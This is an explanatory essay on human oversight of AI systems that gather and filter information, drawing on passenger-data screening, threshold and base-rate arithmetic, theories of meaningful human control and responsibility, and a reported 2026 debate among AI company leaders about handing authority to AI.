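# Human judgement in decisions based on information that AI gathers and filters

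## How machines and people share the work of gathering information

Many decisions about people now begin with data that a machine has selected. Border agencies, police forces, welfare offices and intelligence services hold far more records than their staff could read, so they use software, much of it built on artificial intelligence (AI), to sort the records before anyone decides what to do. An information-gathering system collects, searches, matches, ranks, flags or summarises data for someone who will decide or act on it. That person may still make the final decision but have had no say over which cases the system showed or left out, or how it worded what it showed.

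Air passenger screening is a useful example of how machines and people divide the work, because it extends from collecting data to stopping someone at an airport, and researchers have interviewed the people who do it.

### One booking, from sale to airport stop

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record for its own business use, with the traveller's name and contact details, means of payment, seat, luggage and itinerary. Kuşkonmaz (2026), in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*, traces the use of these records in security to the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States required airlines flying to or from the country to hand over data they had previously shared voluntarily. The European Union later set up its own scheme under *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016). Airlines send the records to a passenger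 information unit, a specialised police or intelligence office in each participating member state, 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed.

The best account of what happens next is *Epistemic fusion* (Glouftsios and Leese, 2022), which draws on interviews with 13 practitioners in 2020 and 2021, nine of them at three of these units. The sample is small, and two of the three units considered themselves among the most advanced in Europe, but the interviewees said that their colleagues elsewhere faced much the same problems.

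Booking data can be wrong because an airline needs to know that somebody has paid for the seat but has no duty to check the rest. One analyst described a "Mr Extra Seat" who appeared to be travelling on seventy flights at once, because passengers had booked spare seats for themselves. A ticket clerk with a customer in a hurry may type a row of ones in place of a passport number. The units write rules to catch such entries (two people on one flight with the same passport number, for instance) and compare the booking with advance passenger information, the identity data that airlines collect at check-in. That comparison has limits, because travellers who check in online usually type in those details themselves. When staff cannot repair a suspect record in the time available, they discard it, so some bookings never reach the analysis.

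The surviving records go through two searches. The simpler one compares names and document numbers with existing lists, such as Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents. The other looks for people who are not on any list. *Operational use of Passenger Data*, a set of training slides from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), describes these people as travellers whom no available critical information links directly to crime. *Expanding travel surveillance*, from the civil liberties group Statewatch, notes that states use booking data in this more experimental way to find people who fit a profile or to examine their companions and travel patterns.

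The profile is a targeting rule that awards points for characteristics of the booking. Glouftsios and Leese give a simplified, fictional example in which passengers get points for being male, being under thirty, paying cash, carrying heavy luggage, flying late at night or changing planes on the way. The system adds up the points for every incoming booking and flags any whose total exceeds a set threshold.

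People use a good deal of judgement in writing the rule, before any booking is checked against it. Analysts may reconstruct the past journeys of a known offender, or start from a tip from police officers who have been following a trafficking network. They may also have an algorithm search old bookings for patterns, but someone then has to tell suspicious patterns from meaningless ones. That takes knowledge of ordinary travel, such as how much luggage people usually carry or which flights business travellers prefer.

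When the system flags a booking, a member of the unit reviews it and decides whether to pass it on. Officers at the airport may then stop and question the traveller, or the authorities may put that person under surveillance.

### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

A widely used vocabulary for this division of work comes from research on human factors in engineering. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sort the things that a machine can take over into four functions:

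- **Information acquisition** is the gathering of data. Here it covers the transfer of bookings from airline to unit.
- **Information analysis** turns data into something that bears on a decision, such as a match with a list or a score.
- **Decision selection** is the choice among possible courses of action: pass the hit on, or drop it.
- **Action implementation** is the carrying out of the choice, in this case the stop at the airport.

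Their central point is that designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and that one system can combine four different settings. In a passenger information unit, for example, acquisition needs almost no human involvement. Scoring is also automatic, though people write the rules for it. Deciding whether to pass on a hit and carrying out the stop remain largely human work.

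Older schemes rank a whole system on a single scale of "levels of automation". A passenger unit would rank somewhere in the middle, which hides the fact that its process starts automatically and ends manually. In 2013, Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods listed among the myths of their field the ideas that autonomy is one-dimensional and that its levels are clearly separated. The University of Colorado's page *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* reproduces their list.

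Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that designers should judge automation mainly by how it affects human performance, because automation changes what people do as well as taking tasks away from them. The passenger case supports this. An analyst without the scoring system would look through bookings for something odd, whereas an analyst with it reads bookings already marked as suspicious and looks for a reason to remove the mark. Someone who is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the other.

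A small change in the display can move a system from analysis to decision selection. An officer who sees a score of 74 still has to work out what to do about it, whereas an officer who sees an instruction to question the passenger already has a proposed decision and need only agree. The security company IDEMIA's *BORDERGUARD Targeting* (2026) brochure advertises instant vetting results with "clear, actionable instructions". A sales brochure shows what border agencies can buy, but gives little evidence of how officers use it.

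The same distinctions apply to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task through many steps and can operate other software. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and on recording the chain from source data to each action. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks an AI system to search ten thousand reports and write a one-page summary. The system does nearly all of the acquisition and analysis but makes no decision for the analyst. The summary shows no score or cut-off, but the system has still selected a few reports and left out the rest.

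### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control of a system in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which the system takes in data, produces an output and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act on a case until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving or watching.

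Passenger screening needs a different label at almost every stage, though people often apply these labels to whole systems. People are out of the loop when a booking is transferred, because nobody approves or watches the individual transfer. Scoring is closer to an on-the-loop arrangement, though only loosely. The system scores each booking by itself, while staff regularly review the targeting rules and change them when they produce too many or too few hits. Staff therefore supervise the rules and may never see a given traveller's score. Once the system flags a booking, a person enters the loop, because EU law requires an individual, non-automated review before the unit passes the case on. At the airport, officers do the work themselves.

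The answer also depends on the passenger. If a traveller's booking scores below the cut-off, nobody at the unit reads it, and the machine's score alone determines that the traveller gets no extra check. An agency may therefore truthfully say that a human reviews every hit, even if its staff review hardly any of the passengers.

Human oversight is a broader term than any of the three positions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it. They distinguish correcting single outputs as they appear from working on the system as a whole, such as recalibrating it after observing its results over many cases. At a passenger unit, staff do the first when they review a hit and the second when they revise a targeting rule. Revising a rule affects far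 more travellers, but people who speak of a human in the loop tend to mean the review of hits.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Having a person in the loop is therefore weak evidence that human control is meaningful. Control is meaningful in this sense when the system responds to the relevant human reasons and its actions can be traced back to someone who understands it.

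### Hits, misses and the threshold

A hit is a record, person or event that the system flags. A false hit is a case that the system flagged but should not have, and a miss is a case that it should have flagged but did not. The threshold is the score above which the system flags a case. The base rate is the share of all cases that really are what the system is meant to find.

Suppose 500 flights carry 200 passengers each, and 20 of the 100,000 passengers are drug couriers. The base rate is then 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. The table gives invented results for one targeting rule at three thresholds.

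| Threshold (points) | Hits | Couriers among the hits | False hits | Misses | Average hits per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5,000 | 19 | 4,981 | 1 | 10 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 16 | 984 | 4 | 2 |
| 80 | 200 | 10 | 190 | 10 | 0.4 |

Raising the threshold spares more innocent travellers but lets more couriers through. No setting of this rule avoids both errors, so whoever sets the threshold chooses between them before any reviewer sees a case.

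The middle row shows what a low base rate does. At 60 points the rule flags 16 of the 20 couriers and leaves alone about 99 per cent of everybody else, which sounds accurate. Yet 984 of its 1,000 hits are false. The reason is simply that innocent passengers are so numerous that 1 per cent of them far outnumber all the couriers. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of real cases that the system flags and *f* the share of all other cases that it flags, then

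share of hits that are correct = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the numbers above, this comes to 1.6 per cent. If couriers made up 2 per cent of passengers and the rule worked as well as before, the figure would rise to about 62 per cent. A reviewer who knows how well a rule performs in tests but not the base rate cannot tell how much weight to give a hit.

Practitioners know that most hits are false. "In most cases, the hits are good guys", one of them told Glouftsios and Leese. The same interviewee's rule of thumb was no more than two hits per flight, because the airport has a limited number of officers and long checks delay everyone. Staff run a new rule on archived bookings to see how many hits it would have produced, then change the points, add characteristics or move the threshold until the number is workable. For example, if a suspect travel agency also serves elderly neighbours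 who dislike booking online, the unit can add characteristics so that the rule does not flag them.

This is sensible management, but it makes the threshold depend partly on the number of officers on duty. In the invented example, a limit of two hits per flight rules out the setting that would have caught three more couriers. The test on archived bookings measures the number of hits, which is much easier to learn than their quality. A real unit also could not fill in the column of misses, because it does not hear about a courier whom nobody stopped unless the police catch that person some other way.

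Human review can remove false hits, but it cannot catch misses, because the reviewer receives only what the system has flagged. It also cannot recover bookings that the unit discarded as unusable. Even when checking hits, a reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of output, despite available evidence to the contrary.

The analyst at the passenger unit makes a real decision, and a traveller whose hit the analyst dismisses is spared an unpleasant hour at the airport. But the analyst considers only two of the two hundred people on a plane, and a rule picked those two for characteristics that someone had earlier marked as suspicious. This raises the question of what a final human decision is worth when a machine chose and shaped the information behind it.

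## Why a person is kept in the decision

The value of a final human decision depends on what the person is there to do. The analyst at a passenger unit is there mainly to remove false hits. Lawmakers and agencies also want people in such processes so that somebody can explain the outcome, listen to the person affected or answer for a mistake. These purposes require different powers and information, and the people who write the rules rarely say which one they have in mind.

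The makers of early expert systems in the 1960s and 1970s tried to minimise human intervention because they saw it as inefficient or inconsistent. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) attributes the later shift towards human involvement to a series of public failures, including the racially biased results of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the American criminal justice system. Required human oversight has since become central to efforts to regulate government algorithms, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021).

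### Nine roles for one person

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that a regulator might want the person to fill. The table applies them to an invented welfare office whose system flags claims as possible fraud.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, unusual circumstances and bias | A caseworker finds that the system confused two people with the same name |
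| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Staff process claims by hand during a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An official explains why payments stopped |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person judged | An official meets the claimant before deciding |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | A manager signs the decision and answers for it |
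| Stand-in | Show that somebody has acted on worries about automation | The ministry can point to an official in the process |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Every accusation waits for a person's approval |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human | The office retains caseworkers it would otherwise dismiss |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A clerk types in the claimant's answers and reads out the result |

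Correcting errors is probably the first reason that comes to mind for keeping a person in the decision, and a case from Michigan shows why. The state's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to find fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, charged them with fraud and, if they failed to reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No human was involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of these findings to be wrong, against 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of review. Even if review is much better than none, it is a poor safeguard when nearly half the accusations that reviewers let through are false.

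A design that suits one of these roles can fail another. An official who corrects errors must have the power to change the result. One who gives reasons does not need that power, but must understand how the system reached the result. If the welfare office trains a clerk to explain every fraud score but gives the clerk no authority to change one, claimants get explanations but the errors remain. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only answer complaints with "that's all the computer will let me do".

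If the office cares only about accuracy, it might remove names and photographs from the files to reduce the risk of prejudice, then give them to an expert who can overturn any score. This might well reduce errors, but it would do little for dignity, because claimants would never speak to anyone. A compulsory one-day wait would stop the system from accusing thousands of people in an afternoon, but a reviewer who learns nothing new during that day will approve the same mistakes. Accountability requires the least from the design, because an official can sign the form without having any power over the decision.

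People also have reasons to blur these purposes. A profession that wants to protect its jobs can argue that its members are needed to catch errors, which may be true. But better software would address concerns about errors, not jobs, so it matters which concern is behind a rule requiring a human. Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" (from "men are better at, machines are better at") for the habit of adding a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses, as if their strengths would simply add up.

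### Must some decisions be human even if a machine is more accurate?

Correction gives only a conditional reason to keep a person. If the machine working alone makes fewer mistakes than the machine with a reviewer, the reason lapses. A more ambitious argument holds that some decisions must be human even then. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision can owe the person it affects more than a correct result.
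2. It owes that person attention to circumstances that the recorded data leave out, which only a human can give.
3. It owes that person a hearing and reasons, which only a human can provide.
4. It owes that person respect, which a machine cannot show.
5. In some decisions these goods are worth the extra errors that human judgement brings.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that judging people involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be, and that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted. Huq (2020) makes the fullest case on the other side in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He examines the possible grounds for such a right in law and finds that none of them supports it in general.

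**More than a correct result.** Few people would deny the first premise outright, but critics object that its defenders underestimate how much accuracy is lost in securing the other goods. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the recorded facts, would do better than clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs up a case and forms a judgement. Huq cites later research on reoffending that supports his claim, including two studies in which probation officers overrode a statistical risk tool and made the predictions less accurate overall.

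That is strong evidence about prediction but weaker evidence about decisions, because a formula that estimates a man's risk of reoffending does not determine how much risk justifies locking him up.

**Attention to the particular case.** Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. The check had flagged her in error, and the error came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into it. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil.

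But discretion that lets an official consider special circumstances also lets irrelevant ones affect the decision. US federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. According to one study he cites, a defendant assigned by chance to a harsh judge might receive a sentence six months longer. Huq accepts that disparity alone does not prove that the non-binding system is worse. Still, it is hard to say that defendants receive individual attention when their sentences depend on which judge they get.

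Taylor's rescue also required somebody to look beyond the information the system supplied. A reviewer who sees only the flag and the data behind it cannot discover the missing circumstance either, so a person at the end of the process may not provide the attention needed.

**A hearing and reasons.** Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, routinely declines to hear cases without explaining why. He adds that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied earlier when they chose the data and what to predict. Where the law fixes in advance which facts count, anything else the claimant might say doesn't affect the decision.

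The second of these replies is less convincing for information-gathering systems. Even if a designer can justify the rule that people with a certain record do not qualify, that does not show that the record belongs to this Catherine Taylor. A human in the loop may not help her much, though, if they never hear from her. Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that work on oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system and neglects whether the person judged has a chance to understand and question the decision.

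**Respect.** Some European lawyers hold that when a machine makes a significant decision about a person, it reduces them to a "data shadow", a partial and often misleading image made of records. Huq doubts that human officials do better. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may go through someone's failings in public and rank them in a few minutes, and some people would prefer an impersonal machine. He also suspects that what now feels dehumanising will seem ordinary to the next generation. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also raises the possibility that public preferences will shift towards AI.

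Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But they cared far more about whether someone had gathered the data for that particular decision or a third party had compiled it. If that result holds elsewhere, an agency that wants people to accept its decisions should worry more about where its data came from than about who signs the decisions.

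The last premise, that keeping a person in the decision is worth the extra errors, is the hardest to defend in general, because the errors may fall on other people. Huq points out that a right to human review helps those who use it, who are not always the people harmed by the machine's errors. People with money or education may appeal more often, and some will talk an official out of a correct decision. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved. If they succeed, the total number of wrong grades goes up. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it odd that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in many such fields.

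Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Courts and regulators would examine how the tool performs across all its cases, including its effects on privacy and equality, and would require improvements. This might do more good than thousands of separate appeals, but it would do less for someone wrongly flagged today who needs the money before the tool is improved. It also depends on someone being able to measure the tool's errors. As the previous section explained, a passenger unit mostly cannot measure its misses.

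Even Huq would keep machines out of decisions that call for morally charged judgement or where there is nothing suitable to predict. The case for a human is clearest in these decisions, but it doesn't conflict with accuracy, because there is no agreed fact for the machine to get right. Where such a fact exists, the argument needs its last premise, and its defenders have to make the case separately for each kind of decision.

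### The public dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued about the same question for society as a whole. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) described a view held by some employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and that in many cases it should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

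Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had told The New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. As she reports the reasoning, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI prevents disasters better than people can. But Amodei had also spoken of "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if that meant worse decisions. This is close to the conclusion of the five-step argument above.

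Anthropic's rivals had already begun to object to the idea of handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

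Amodei answered in a post on the day the Axios report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too used the words "a terrible idea", in his case about handing governance to AI. His view was "mixed" on letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing them of repeating slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report. Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, according to *Anthropic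 chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The two sides' stated positions are closer than their tone suggests, since both reject government by AI and both sell systems that automate more and more work. The distinction between governing and completing a task makes sense for cars and cancer drugs but helps less with information-gathering systems. Sorting a hundred thousand bookings is a task, but the result determines whom the state stops at the airport. People could also keep every formal power and still no longer understand events. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

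### Who answers for the result

Even someone unpersuaded by these arguments may want a person in the decision so that somebody answers for it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We usually hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. A learning machine may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either of them, and blaming the machine makes little sense.

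*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) mentions a contrasting problem, which Maximilian Kiener calls responsibility abundance, in which so many people might be to blame that nobody can divide the responsibility clearly. A wrongful stop at an airport is often closer to this. For example, a ticket clerk mistypes a passport number, an analyst writes a loose rule, a colleague passes on the hit and an officer acts on it.

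A human in the loop appears to solve both problems by making one person responsible for the decision. Crootof and colleagues think that person may legitimately be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

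In two of the cases that Crootof and colleagues describe, accidents happened partly because the operators lacked information. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a flaw in the automated flight-control system, and regulators found that Boeing had misled them about it, which left pilots with inadequate training material. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and the indicator showing which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while the people who developed and deployed the system faced no known consequences.

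The same can happen to a caseworker who approves a false accusation because the screen didn't show the document that would have disproved it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that arrangements that keep a human in the decision often fail for reasons outside that person's control, and urges lawmakers to assign responsibility without "scapegoating".

Two recent sets of experiments examined how people judge responsibility in these arrangements. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten short flights, and each time something went wrong they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. The correct action was available in every round except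 the last, in which every action led to a crash so that everyone experienced a failure.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the outcome. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt, so people seem to need only a fairly narrow choice to feel responsible, as long as it is a real one. The one-action group also made the most accurate decisions, as expected, because the AI had already picked the right answer. These people were formally still in the loop and could refuse the action, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. The participants were novices with nothing real at stake, and the study measured their own sense of responsibility rather than blame from others.

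Nyilasy and colleagues measured how people assign responsibility, in four studies with about 1,800 participants. They described a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loan applications, without indicating which member was at fault. One member was always human, and the other was either a colleague or an AI system. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI, even when they had to imagine themselves as the human. One reason appears to be that participants saw the AI as less free to act on its own, though this accounted for less than half of the effect in the study that tested it.

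These cases were imagined, and the researchers did not vary how much real choice the human had. Nobody has yet shown both effects in the same experiment. If both hold outside the laboratory, a reviewer whose system leaves only one sensible option will feel less responsible for the decision than one with a real choice, but other people may blame that reviewer more than they would if the reviewer had worked with a human instead of the system.

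## What makes human control meaningful

It seems unfair to blame a reviewer for a decision that someone else had in effect already made. Saying when blame would be fair requires an account of what it means to control such a decision. The best-developed accounts came from a debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention.

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Critics feared that these weapons would fail to tell civilians from combatants, and that nobody would be responsible when the weapons killed the wrong people. Some also thought it wrong to let any machine make life-and-death decisions, however well it worked.

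The word "meaningful" was included because a human can easily be present without exercising real control. Weapons researchers Horowitz and Scharre write that an operator may only press a button "in a reflex when a light goes on". According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, an operator in the military "kill chain" often knows only what the system provides, has little time to decide and can be swayed by how the system presents the information. An analyst reviewing a flagged booking faces much the same problems.

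### Tracking and tracing

Governments and campaigners broadly agreed that they wanted meaningful control but not on what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered the first full philosophical account. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may be unable to leave the house even when he sees a stranger in trouble outside, so his behaviour does not respond to a reason that he himself accepts. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but the process is not their own because the reasons are somebody else's.

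Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process by which people act. This gives them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

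A system tracks a relevant fact when it would act differently if that fact were different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work perfectly, but it was detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good record therefore does not establish tracking, because the cases so far may not include one that would expose the mistake.

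Tracking comes in degrees. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* stresses that it depends more on how closely the machine's behaviour follows a person's reasons than on a causal link between the two. The person can therefore be far from the action. A self-driving car that obeys traffic law tracks the reasons of the legislators, even when its passenger would like to go faster. For the same reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a human to approve every attack by an autonomous weapon shortly before it happens. But they thought the weapons of their day would fail the tracking condition on a real battlefield.

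The tracing condition requires one person to have both understanding and a sense of responsibility. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The condition is not met, because the understanding and the sense of responsibility belong to different people.

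Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier moment, as it does for a drunk driver who could not control the car but chose to drink before driving. In van den Hoven's example, a pilot should check before a flight whether the cockpit systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. The designers must make this check possible.

Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, and that control is part of why the commander is culpable.

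### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with the person doing the overseeing. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and work out what someone would need in order to achieve it:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing is only a "pseudo-option".
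- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may meet every other condition.

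Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, according to Sterz and colleagues, so they sum up their view as

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions.

Gaube and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, extend the analysis to the whole organisation. Under their 2026 definition, somebody must deliberately assign oversight, which may be spread across several people and offices. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. They describe three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes charge when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either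 would alone. This requires appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI working together performed significantly worse overall than the better of the two alone. They did worse on decision tasks but better on tasks that involved creating something.

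Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. At a passenger unit, reviewing a single hit is part of the real-time layer, while revising a targeting rule is part of the systemic layer. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties, such as a hospital officer who uses patient reports to order the retraining of a diagnostic system. One person may work in more than one layer.

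### The official and the file

A simple case shows how these accounts differ. Suppose an official must read each applicant's file and sign the decision before a disability allowance is granted or refused. Each applicant has about sixty papers on record, and a software assistant picks the ten most recent for the file. One applicant's best evidence is a doctor's letter from three years ago saying that her condition is permanent. The software leaves the letter out, and the official refuses the claim, which is a reasonable decision based on the ten papers.

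In the first case, the official cannot see the selection rule, change it or obtain the other fifty papers. The official's signature is then not enough on any of the three accounts. The decision fails the tracking condition, because the official would have refused the claim whatever the letter said. By Sterz and colleagues' criteria, the official has causal power, since an approval would have taken effect, but lacks epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues hold that monitoring first requires the relevant signs to be available to the overseer, and here they are not.

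Now suppose a line on the screen explains that the file holds the ten most recent papers. The official learns that older evidence may be missing, but not what it contains. This improves the official's epistemic access, and the official may now understand the assistant well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. But the official still decides without taking the letter into account. If the official cannot act on the knowledge, having it makes the official easier to blame without helping the applicant.

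An official who can change the assistant's selection rule might tell it to include every doctor's letter, whatever its date. This is oversight in the systemic layer, and it improves tracking because the selection now follows the official's view of what matters. It helps later applicants more than those whose claims the official has already refused. But an official who never sees the omitted papers can't fully judge the effects of the change. Adding medical letters may push out the employer's statement that the next applicant needs, and nobody would notice.

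The official's power to request the other fifty papers could save this applicant's case, but only if the official uses it. Nothing in a tidy file of ten papers suggests that an eleventh would change the result.

The accounts disagree about an official who could ask for the papers but never does. Tracing requires only that somebody be in a position to understand the system, and this official probably is. Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to have sufficient knowledge. Unless knowing that papers are missing is sufficient, the official lacks that knowledge and, by their formula, is not morally responsible for the refusal, which seems too lenient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven handle the case better. On their account, the official is responsible for the refusal because of an earlier failure to ask, like the pilot who skipped the check.

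A larger disagreement concerns whose control matters. Suppose the legislature has decided that only recent evidence should count, and a civil servant at the ministry wrote the selection rule to carry out that decision. The assistant tracks the legislature's reasons, and the civil servant understands the rule and can answer for it. The allowance system may then be under meaningful human control on the 2018 account, even though the official who signs the letter has no influence over the selection. Sterz and colleagues would still judge that official an ineffective overseer if the missing papers matter to the risk. An agency can therefore be right that its decisions are under meaningful human control even when the official who signs them lacks that control.

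None of the three accounts treats selection by a machine as a fault in itself. Sterz and colleagues even say that preselecting outputs for review can help an overseer. In their example, a hiring tool sets aside the evaluations that were obviously fair so that a person can concentrate on the rest. This works only if the tool identifies those evaluations correctly. They also point out that understanding a system's input can be as important as understanding its output, but the official in the allowance office cannot judge the input from the file.

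### Objections to the phrase

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report complaints that "meaningful human control" is ill-defined, ignores the setting in which a system operates and gives no concrete guidance on design. A legal chapter, *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control a legal perspective* (2024), calls the concept "relatively indeterminate and difficult to operationalize".

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues respond with four properties that engineers can work towards:

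- The system has explicit boundaries, which cover the moral as well as the technical conditions in which it should operate.
- The people and the AI work with compatible representations of the task and of each other.
- A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

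The property about responsibility applies clearly in the allowance office, where an official who cannot obtain the other papers should not be the only one held responsible for a refusal that depended on them. The property about boundaries is harder to apply, because somebody must first decide which evidence morally matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whose reasons a system should follow.

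Sterz and colleagues defend some vagueness as deliberate. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that a person can disregard the ranking. This is a fair reply, but they don't say how much causal power or knowledge is enough in a given setting, which a court or a purchasing department would want to know. The concept is therefore more useful for ruling out bad arrangements than for certifying good ones.

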